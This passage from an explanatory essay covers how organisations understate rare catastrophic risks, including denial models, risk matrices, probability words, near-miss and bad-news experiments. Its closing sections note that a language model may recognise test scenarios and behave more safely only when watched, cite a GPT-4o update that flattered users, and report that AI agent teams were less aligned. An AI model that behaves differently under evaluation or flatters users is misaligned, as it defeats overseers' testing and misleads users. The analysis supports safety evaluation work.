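If your colleagues accept the news, you do best to accept it too, because work on the bad project stops and there is nothing left to dread. If you accept it while they deny it, they keep working on the harmful project, and you lose 1 when the harm arrives and another 1 in dread beforehand. Joining them in denial makes the outcome worse, since your own work adds to the damage, but it replaces the dread with some hope. The hope is imperfect, because a person who habitually suppresses bad news can't fully trust her own optimism and goes back to the original 90%. In this example it is still enough to make denial the better choice.

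The team can therefore settle into realism or into denial with exactly the same evidence. Bénabou's condition for this is

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L),

where q is the initial chance of a good project, H and L are the values of a good and a bad one, and a is the weight on a person's own work. The left side measures the ordinary temptation to believe that the project is good, and the right side the losses that deluded colleagues inflict. In the example the left side is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the right side is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the condition holds. Both outcomes are then stable as long as feelings about the future matter neither too little nor too much, which here means a weight between about 0.7 and 1.2 relative to the result.

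The condition can hold only if L is negative, meaning that carrying on after bad news does harm. If the bad project is instead still worth 0.1, colleagues who ignore the news and keep working raise a realist's score from 0 to 0.1. Their denial makes the news less painful to accept, so you have less reason to deny it yourself. Bénabou's example is a bank that issues ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession. Optimism in such a business limits itself and can even be useful, but it is contagious in a bank that has staked its survival on risky securities.

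Denial also spreads down a hierarchy more easily than up, because a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates more than theirs hurt the leader. Bénabou expects it to be most common where people cannot easily leave, and in ventures with new and complex technology that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster. He also explains why an organisation might protect dissenters in advance and then turn on them. Its members can see before any news arrives that they will need someone to tell them the truth, but they may all prefer not to hear it if the news is bad.

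The weakest point is the step from individuals to organisations. Bénabou cited experiments in which people who learned their rank on an IQ test adjusted too little to bad news, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking in a whole firm or market.

### Releasing with full knowledge of the risk

A company can also release something dangerous without losing, distorting or denying any information. Suppose a release earns the company $100 million but might cause $10 billion of harm, and the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It then risks losing $1 billion, so the release is profitable on average whenever the probability of harm is below 10%. If the company had to bear the full cost, the limit would be 1%.

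At a risk of 5%, the company expects to gain $100 million and lose $50 million, while the expected harm to everyone is $500 million. Its managers can understand the danger perfectly and still release. Vaughan rejected this kind of amoral calculation by managers as an explanation for Challenger. If the release were worth another $100 million to customers, the proper limit would rise to 2%. A rival about to launch raises the company's own limit, because delay becomes more expensive.

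The limit may be even higher for the person who decides. A director who gets $1 million for a launch, and would lose a job worth $5 million to him after a disaster, gains on average from any launch with a risk of disaster below 20%.

This model may also explain why the engineer is more cautious than the director. If she counts all of the harm and he counts only a tenth of it, they will disagree about how much precaution to take, so he will discount her alarms. A law that made the company pay for the whole harm would then lower its limit and also bring the director's wishes closer to the engineer's, which would make more of her warnings credible.

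### Telling the models apart

All five models can lead to the same ferry fire, but they should leave different evidence. If the hierarchy filtered the warning, the written estimates should fall from one level to the next, and the original test report should surprise the director. If he discounted the warning because he thought the engineer too cautious, the estimate should reach him unchanged, and he should respond more strongly to physical proof or to the same finding from someone he considers neutral. If pay rewards agreement, estimates should move towards the supervisor's view after he states it, which a company could test by collecting estimates before he speaks.

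Denial and cold calculation are harder to tell apart, because in both cases decision-makers receive the evidence and go ahead. Their personal investments are better evidence than their statements. Someone who privately knows that a project is dangerous should avoid having a stake in it, while someone in denial will keep one.

Bénabou reports several such findings from finance. Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or financial analysts covering other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, and were slower to sell when prices fell. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never sold them, though they could have at nearly any point. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its shares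 until the last day. These choices suggest that people were optimistic rather than knowingly gambling with other people's money, but do not show why they were optimistic. An Enron clerk, for example, may never have received a warning. Foote and colleagues (2012) offer better evidence on this point. They found that banks' own analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had started to drop nationwide.

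The two explanations also predict opposite effects from a common remedy, giving staff a larger stake in the company's fate. If the problem is that decision makers escape the consequences of a disaster, a larger stake should make them more careful. In Bénabou's model, it can do the reverse because it exposes each person more to colleagues' mistakes. When the weight on a person's own work in the example falls from 50% to 30%, realism is no longer stable, and the whole team ends up in denial.

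## How risk estimates and scores understate rare, severe hazards

In these models, the ferry engineer starts with a sound estimate, such as a 10% chance of fire, and the organisation then loses or distorts it. But staff can also understate a hazard earlier, when they turn their evidence into a probability, a score, a colour or a word. These mistakes are hardest to catch for rare, severe hazards, because there are few past cases to check the result against.

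### Multiplying small probabilities

Suppose the ferry has three protections against a battery fire: a sensor that cuts off charging, a pump that cools the cells and a mist system that puts out flames. Each fails one time in 1,000 when the crew needs it. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others no more likely, the chance that all three fail is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion.

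Now suppose that all three draw power from the same switchboard, and that a tenth of each one's failures happen because the switchboard is down. Each protection still fails one time in 1,000, so its own test record looks the same as before. But the switchboard fails one time in 10,000 and disables all three, so the chance of losing them all is about one in 10,000. Multiplying the three failure rates understated this risk by a factor of 100,000.

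Adding a fourth protection to the same switchboard would lower the calculated probability that all of them fail to one in a trillion, but would barely change the real probability. Even a minor shared cause produces a large error. If the switchboard accounted for only one failure in a hundred, the calculated probability for three protections would still be too low by a factor of 10,000.

Kroll and colleagues add that such calculations often rely on the manufacturer's own failure rates and assume proper maintenance. Poor maintenance can be a shared cause of failures, since a company that stops inspecting its pumps may well stop inspecting its sensors too.

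The space shuttle's computers show both the value and the limits of backups. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the Challenger commission's report, explains that four identical computers checked each other's results, and the system dropped any computer that disagreed with the rest. This protected the crew against faulty hardware. But all four ran the same algorithm, so a programming error could have made them all give the same wrong answer. To catch such errors, NASA instead relied on a separate group that tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and Feynman rated this checking very highly.

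### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose that every flight had the same probability p of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that such a record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

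A shuttle that killed its crew on almost 12% of flights would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of a clean record this long. The 12% figure is the 95% upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true risk was probably lower, but the record alone could not rule out any rate below that bound. After n successes without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident gave little evidence about which estimate was right. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the record should have raised the odds in the managers' favour by a factor of less than 1.3. To bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk down to 1 in 100,000, NASA would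 have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for about 820 years.

NASA had better evidence than its own short record. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman questioned whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

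Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about the risk of the shuttle's main engines failing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. People with more at stake in the engine seem to have trusted it more, whether or not they were managers.

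A clean record also depends on what counts as a failure. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as one, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA also limited the blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, although it had already found cracks after that long. Several of the 24 safe flights also came back with eroded seals. An analyst who records only whether the crew came home misses these problems. Feynman pointed out that if the chance of disaster is not tiny, flights should show troubles and near failures first.

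### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank their hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or score that determines how urgently the organisation deals with the hazards in it.

Suppose a chemical company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. An explosion with a 0.1% chance would cost $100 billion, so it gets a 1 for likelihood, a 5 for severity and a score of 5. A leak with a 10% chance would cost $10 million, so it gets a 3 for both and a score of 9. The company deals with the leak first, even though the expected loss is $1 million for the leak and $100 million for the explosion.

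The ranking is backwards because the company multiplied ratings that work like logarithms. On its scales, one step up in likelihood means ten times the probability, and one step up in severity means a hundred times the loss. It should have added the ratings and counted severity twice, which gives 1 + 10 = 11 for the explosion and 3 + 6 = 9 for the leak. The two-point gap correctly represents a hundredfold difference in expected loss.

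*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and two users may rank the same pair of risks in opposite orders. When more severe hazards tend to be rarer, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

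Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example of a risk matrix that ranks hazards in the wrong order. The matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. It rates a hazard as low risk if both scores are low, and as medium risk if only one is high. In the example, frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and risk is frequency times severity. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales is rated low, with a risk of 0.14, while a hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.1 is rated medium, with a risk of only 0.065. In this case, the matrix gets every comparison between a low and a medium hazard backwards, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

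Even a risk matrix with consistent colouring can understate rare catastrophes. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains what follows from three modest requirements: red cells must always mean more risk than green ones, a small increase in risk must not turn green straight into red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid allows. Cox proved that a matrix meeting these requirements must have green cells across the whole lowest-likelihood row, however severe the harm. On a grid of three equal rows and columns, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green, while a 50% chance of half that harm is yellow, even though the first risk has the higher expected harm.

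Risk matrices sometimes overrate rarer, larger events. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the weekly spill ranks higher because each spill is larger. Yet the small spills add up to more than 52 pounds a week. The top frequency category has no upper limit, so the rating doesn't show how much more often the small spills happen. Similarly, an open-ended severity category doesn't show how large a catastrophe is. In the criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service, one death and harm to a large number of patients both fall in the highest category.

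Defenders of matrices usually say that they are quick, that staff from different professions can use them, and that filling one in makes people discuss what could go wrong. Vatanpour and colleagues also found that the problem was limited in practice. They placed 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood in a matrix. The rarer infections tended to be more severe, but the matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Even so, some risks in the low category were 1,000 times larger than others. The researchers recommend continuing to use the matrix to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

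That defence is reasonable when colleagues fill in the matrix and argue over it together. It is weaker when the director sees only the ten highest scores, because the swelling battery cells, ranked thirty-first of forty, would never come up for discussion.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Reports often give a danger's probability as a word instead of a number, partly because numbers can seem falsely precise. But organisations define these words differently. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reports that "unlikely" officially means less than 33% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 20–45% in American intelligence and 15–20% in British defence intelligence. By the IPCC's definition, a ferry fire is "unlikely" whether its probability is 30% or 0.1%.

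Readers often ignore the official meanings of probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers what probabilities the IPCC meant in various sentences. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences gave a median of 33%, the same as for "unlikely", although about half of them could look up the definitions at any time. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same tendency in 24 countries, with readers choosing probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

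In these results, readers on average thought the events more probable than the authors meant, which counts against the idea that vague words always make rare dangers seem rarer. The words may still affect what people pay attention to. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, found that people took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean a probability of around 20%. But when 481 British residents chose a reason to complete a forecast, 97% of those who read "unlikely" picked a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". It is less clear that this changes behaviour. In an earlier study they cite, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". Their own experiments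 gave mixed results on whether the wording affected how concerned people were.

Professionals also disagree about what these words mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 Scottish avalanche forecasters how many slopes in 100 would avalanche if triggering one was "likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64. Some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance high when an avalanche could kill someone.

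Forecasters warn the public using a five-level scale, and scientists intend the danger to multiply from one level to the next. The same study found that most respondents treated the levels as more or less evenly spaced. Only about one in ten users and one in five forecasters gave estimates that rose by more at each step. Respondents overestimated the chance of triggering an avalanche but underestimated how much it grows at the higher levels. The answer format made this worse because it allowed nothing between 0 and 1 in 100. Still, the chemical company made a similar mistake when it treated a severity of 5 as only slightly worse than a 3.

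Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the intended numerical range appears beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports. Readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets, and by 32% when no range was shown. A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up with the range, made much less difference. A ferry engineer would therefore do better to write "unlikely (5–10%)" than to rely on a glossary.

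### Passed tests as evidence of AI safety

AI companies often judge models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Kroll and colleagues warn against mistaking good scores for safety. They give the example of an American algorithm that helped decide which high-risk patients would receive care, using healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Black patients spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. A test of its cost predictions could have given an excellent score without revealing the problem.

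The shuttle calculation also applies to a model that passes every test. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is about 0.3%. For a service that answers ten million prompts a day, that could mean up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The bound holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask. If they are variations on 20 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 20 prompts, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. Attackers also look for prompts that nobody thought to test. A test for one danger also provides little evidence about another, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when a GPT-4o update passed its release tests and then flattered users excessively.

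The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Unlike a rubber seal, a language model may recognise an artificial scenario and answer more cautiously. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always answers those safely, only about 100 of the 1,000 passes provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognises every test, even a million passes would set no limit on how often it gives dangerous answers to real users.

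## Experiments on near misses and bad news

The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident could not show whether NASA's engineers or its managers had the better estimate of the risk, but may still have made the shuttle feel safe. Researchers can rarely tell from a real programme's records how much of its managers' confidence came from luck and how much from sound engineering. In an experiment, they can separate the two by giving two groups the same decision with the same odds and changing only the outcome. Other experiments test whether people pass on bad news. Most participants are students or online volunteers responding to invented scenarios.

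### The same decision with a different ending

Outcome bias persists even when people know everything that the decision maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The man recovered in one version of the case and died in another.

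The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

Students might have suspected that a real physician knew more than the scenario revealed, so Baron and Hershey gave 40 other students a set of simple gambles. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he took the $200, which they rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have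 won.

Outcome bias may arise partly because an outcome draws people's attention to the reasons for expecting it. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, students gave less weight to the reasons for operating, relative to the reasons against, when they read that a physician's patient had died than when they read that the patient had lived. Fischhoff's students had similarly changed their minds about which facts in a passage were relevant. But Baron and Hershey did not find this shift when patients made the decision themselves, although the outcome bias remained.

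The original heart-surgery experiment had only 20 students, and each saw both endings, so some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The difference was 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect by the standards of psychology. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

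Most of Baron and Hershey's students thought that outcomes should not count, but only 44 of the participants in the replication did. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success. The rest counted the outcome and apparently thought this was fair, so a company can't assume that its reviewers will try to ignore the result.

Professionals with a lot at stake show a similar tendency. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it gave them almost no information.

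In a real company, a bad outcome can be fair evidence against a manager. Baron and Hershey point out that reviewers usually don't know everything the manager knew, so an accident is a reason to suspect that he had seen warnings. This reasoning is weaker when written records show more of what he knew. It also doesn't justify the praise that managers receive for lucky results. If skipping a test leads to failure one time in 20, 19 out of 20 managers who skip it will look competent and a little faster than their colleagues.

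### Near misses that pass for successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. It should reveal a hazard more clearly than a smooth success does. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people judge the two differently. Students, NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and differently after the failure. The participants who worked on real missions also gave the manager credit for good luck.

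In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often the wheels failed, but only some participants also read a paragraph about past near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often. In one version, described in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), a sandstorm had a 40% chance of destroying the wheels. About three quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

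Both groups could state the 40% figure correctly. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish calculated risk, the probability a person would give if asked, from felt risk, how dangerous the situation seems. In their account, a near miss lowers felt risk and can leave calculated risk unchanged. They suggest that felt risk comes from quick associations, such as linking sandstorms with safe arrivals, while calculated risk comes from following rules.

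If this is right, a company could record an accurate probability in its risk register and still discount the hazard. The ferry director might agree that a swollen battery cell has a 10% chance of causing a fire, but remember a summer of safe crossings and keep the charging rate unchanged. Giving him the correct probability would not help, because he already accepts it.

*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021) offers a related explanation based on base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something generally happens. In this account, people who think about a near miss concretely give more weight to its details and less to the general odds.

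### When a lucky escape should reassure

Surviving a danger sometimes justifies greater confidence. If each sandstorm is known to have a 40% chance of destroying the wheels, surviving three storms does not change the risk from the fourth. But suppose the 40% is an average of two possibilities that seem equally likely: sturdy wheels that fail in 10% of storms, and fragile ones that fail in 70%. Sturdy wheels survive three storms 73% of the time, and fragile ones only 3%. If the wheels survive three storms, the chance that they are sturdy rises from 50% to 96%, and the risk from the next storm falls from 40% to about 12%.

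Some of Dillon and Tinsley's participants may have reasoned like this, and repeated the 40% only because the researchers had given it to them. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. Their conclusion depends on participants having believed the numbers they stated.

In a near miss, unlike in a run of clean successes, something visibly goes wrong. Suppose the ferry's battery design is either dangerous or fairly safe, and both seem equally likely. In the dangerous design, a cell gives off smoke on 10% of crossings, and half of those incidents become fires. In the safer design, a cell gives off smoke on 1% of crossings, and a tenth of those incidents become fires. Before the first crossing, the chance of a fire on that crossing is 2.55%.

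A cell smokes on that crossing, but no fire follows. This would happen on 5% of crossings with the dangerous design and 0.9% with the safer one, so the chance that the design is dangerous rises from 50% to 85%. The risk of a fire on the next crossing rises to about 4.3%. A director who knew only that the ferry had arrived safely would have lowered his estimate of that risk slightly, to 2.49%.

The absence of a fire is still mildly reassuring. Someone who knew about the smoke but not how the crossing ended would put the chance of a dangerous design at 91%, and would be right to lower it to 85% on learning that the ferry arrived safely. The mistake is to take the safe arrival into account while ignoring the smoke.

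### Near misses that raise caution

How people interpret a near miss can change what they do next. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) summarises research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) on decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

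People seem to interpret a near miss more cautiously when it causes visible damage. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who read about an earlier hurricane that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about past storms. A near miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. Willingness to take risks was the same in all groups, but a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which helped to explain their choices.

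Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, and other experiments have found that near misses make people more careful. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments with 841 students. Each student chose a house in a simulated world 400 times, earning points while disasters struck two of the three villages at rates shown on the screen. When a disaster hit a student's own house, the share who moved on the next turn rose by about 50 percentage points. When it hit neighbouring houses but spared the student's own, the share rose by 8 or 14 percentage points, depending on the type of disaster. Both of these smaller increases were about 0.3 standard deviations. Disasters in another village had no clear effect.

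This does not directly contradict the earlier results, because the students saw their neighbours' houses turn black on the map, which resembles a near miss with obvious damage. The students also knew the odds, so the near miss gave them no new information. Their caution was often brief, since those who suffered several disasters must have returned to a risky village between disasters.

The threat of punishment may also make a near miss more frightening. In two experiments with 2,049 participants, *Near-Miss Deterrence* reports that people who cheated and narrowly escaped punishment reduced their cheating about as much as people who were punished. Similarly, a manager who was almost dismissed over a near miss may remember it differently from one who was never at risk of blame.

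Field evidence is mixed too. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Dow and Cutter (1998) of how people responded when Hurricane Fran approached in 1996, soon after Hurricane Bertha had missed South Carolina. The study found no evidence that the earlier false alarm had made people ignore the later warning. In organisations, staff may not report a near miss in the first place. Peter Madsen has studied this problem using the NASA flight data described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

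The experiments suggest that a near miss reassures people when it leaves no visible trace and alarms them when they can see how close they came to harm. They therefore do not support a general rule that near misses breed complacency. An incident report that reads "cell vented, no damage, service resumed" leaves out how close the event came to causing harm, which is the information most likely to make a director cautious. People also interpret the same event differently. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item scale, developed with 298 respondents, that measures whether a person tends to see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability or of resilience. A company's response could therefore depend on who reviews the incident.

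### Advisers who believe their own bias

Even without a near miss, people can misjudge a danger because their role gives them a reason to. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked participants to value a company while acting for one side in its sale. Their public valuations favoured their own side. The researchers then asked for private valuations, and these were also biased even though participants were paid for accuracy.

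An adviser who knowingly slants a report should give a different answer when honesty is rewarded. These participants did not, which suggests they were in denial rather than lying deliberately. Disclosure rules and penalties for lying may therefore have little effect on an auditor or a safety engineer who has come to believe the convenient answer.

The participants were playing a part for a short time. Real auditors have training, professional standards and a reputation to protect, which could weaken the bias, but they also have clients who pay them for years, which could strengthen it. The experiment can't show which of these influences is greater. It does show that people's sincere belief in a judgement is poor evidence that they reached it independently. Rocketdyne's engineers, for example, may well have believed their low estimate of the chance that the shuttle's engines would fail.

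### Keeping quiet and blaming the messenger

An engineer who judges a danger correctly still has to report it. In the experiment described in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970), students learned that there was an urgent message from home for another participant. Some learned that the news was good, and others that it was bad. Students were more likely to tell him which kind of news it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

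The students had not caused the bad news and had no reason to fear punishment for it. They may have wanted to spare the other person's feelings or avoid an awkward scene. Bond and Anderson (1987), in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, tried to separate these motives. Participants gave another person the results of an intelligence test. They took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when the other person could see them, but not when they were out of sight. Sympathy should not depend on being visible, so this result suggests that people hesitate partly because of how they will appear to others.

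A delay of a few seconds in a laboratory is very different from an engineer leaving test results out of a report. The engineer has much stronger reasons both to stay silent, which could protect her job, and to speak up, since silence could kill passengers. The experiments show only that people can be reluctant to pass on bad news even without a boss, a deadline or a bonus. A company that removes the penalties for speaking up should therefore expect some of the reluctance to remain.

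People who fear being disliked for bringing bad news have some reason to. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people regard someone who brings them bad news. In one, participants entered a random draw for a small amount of money, and an assistant read out the result. Losers liked the assistant less than winners did, although the assistant had no influence over the draw. They did not extend this dislike to bystanders.

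The researchers think that when something bad happens by chance, people look for a reason and settle on the person nearest to it. Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. Those who disliked the messenger also tended to believe that the messenger had wanted them to lose. The dislike diminished when they learned that the messenger meant well.

A safety engineer's most valuable warnings are about dangers that nobody expected, and those are the warnings for which people will like her least. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the director discounts an engineer's alarms if he believes that she is more cautious than he is. If bad news also makes him suspicious of her motives, one accurate warning could lead him to discount the next. That effect is a guess, because the experiments measured liking and beliefs about motives after a single message.

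### Facts that only one person holds

A group can also miss a warning when everyone is willing to speak. Suppose that an engineer knows the ferry's battery cells swell in hot weather, a planner knows that the summer timetable requires fast charging at midday, and a buyer knows that the supplier has switched to a weaker casing. They would see the danger only if they combined these facts, but they are likely to spend the meeting discussing the leaking door seal, which all three already know about.

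*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an experiment on how dividing information among a group's members affects their decision. Groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president, and the full set of facts favoured candidate A. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When each member saw only some of A's strengths, 18% did, even though the members of each group together still had all the information they needed.

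Simple probability partly explains why groups often fail to bring up facts that only one member knows, even when nobody is hiding anything. If each person in a group of four independently mentions any given fact with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A fact that only one of them knows will come up 30% of the time.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) confirmed the basic result in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, which combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of those that only one member knew, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all of it. Whether people met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.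 Groups that mentioned more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions.

Because researchers design these tasks so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, the eightfold difference is not an estimate of how often company meetings go wrong. In an ordinary meeting, what everyone knows is usually a decent guide. But a new hazard fits the experimental design fairly well, since at first only the person who ran the test knows about it, and everything the rest of the group knows suggests that the project is fine.

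A longer meeting would help only if people used the extra time to ask for facts that had not come up yet. The finding also weakens the common assumption that a hazard gets proper attention if the person who knows about it attends the meeting.

### Warnings that managers hear and set aside

Mark Keil, an American researcher who studies failing software projects, has run experiments on how people report and respond to bad news. Participants typically read about a project in serious trouble and say what they would do. In *Reporting Bad News on Software Projects*, Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) found that Americans were more willing to report a problem when they could shift the blame to someone else, but found no clear effect among South Koreans. A rule that people will not be held responsible for faults they find might therefore lead to more warnings, at least among Americans.

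Other experiments study how people respond to a warning once they have received it. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) call a decision maker's failure to act on a report of bad news the "deaf effect". In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, they found that people took a warning more seriously when it came from someone credible. In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found that managers were more likely to heed an auditor they saw as a partner than one they saw as an opponent.

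Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's participants came to believe valuations that suited their own side, so an auditor who becomes a trusted partner may stop seeing the problems. One who keeps a distance may see them clearly but be ignored. Neither experiment tested both effects, and the best distance probably depends on whether the auditor can stop the project or only advise.

Managers may also continue a troubled project because they have already spent so much on it. In *A Cross-Cultural Study on Escalation of Commitment Behavior in Software Projects*, Keil, Tan and colleagues (2000) ran matching experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore. Participants were more willing to continue a troubled project when more of its budget was gone, and less willing when they thought it riskier. The first tendency is not always a mistake, because a project that has used 90% of its budget may need only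 the last 10% to finish, and that can be worth paying for even if starting the project was a bad idea. It becomes discounting when the money already spent makes a warning seem less serious than it is.

These studies are closer to a release decision than a message about a phone call is, but participants still only say what they would do. Someone who would cancel an imaginary project might not cancel a real one that 50 colleagues depend on. Others might be more careful with a real project because they would have to answer for the result.

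### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work at AI companies, including writing and testing software. An agent can therefore fail to report a hazard before any employee has had a chance to notice it. Results from experiments on agents do not necessarily apply to human staff, but researchers can run the same team of agents dozens of times and read everything its members wrote, which no study of a real company allows.

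Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found across 12 tasks that teams of AI agents could do the work better than single agents but adhere less closely to the ethical standards their developers had trained into them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In their main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

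In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so any program that kept to the budget would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings, much as a company does before a launch.

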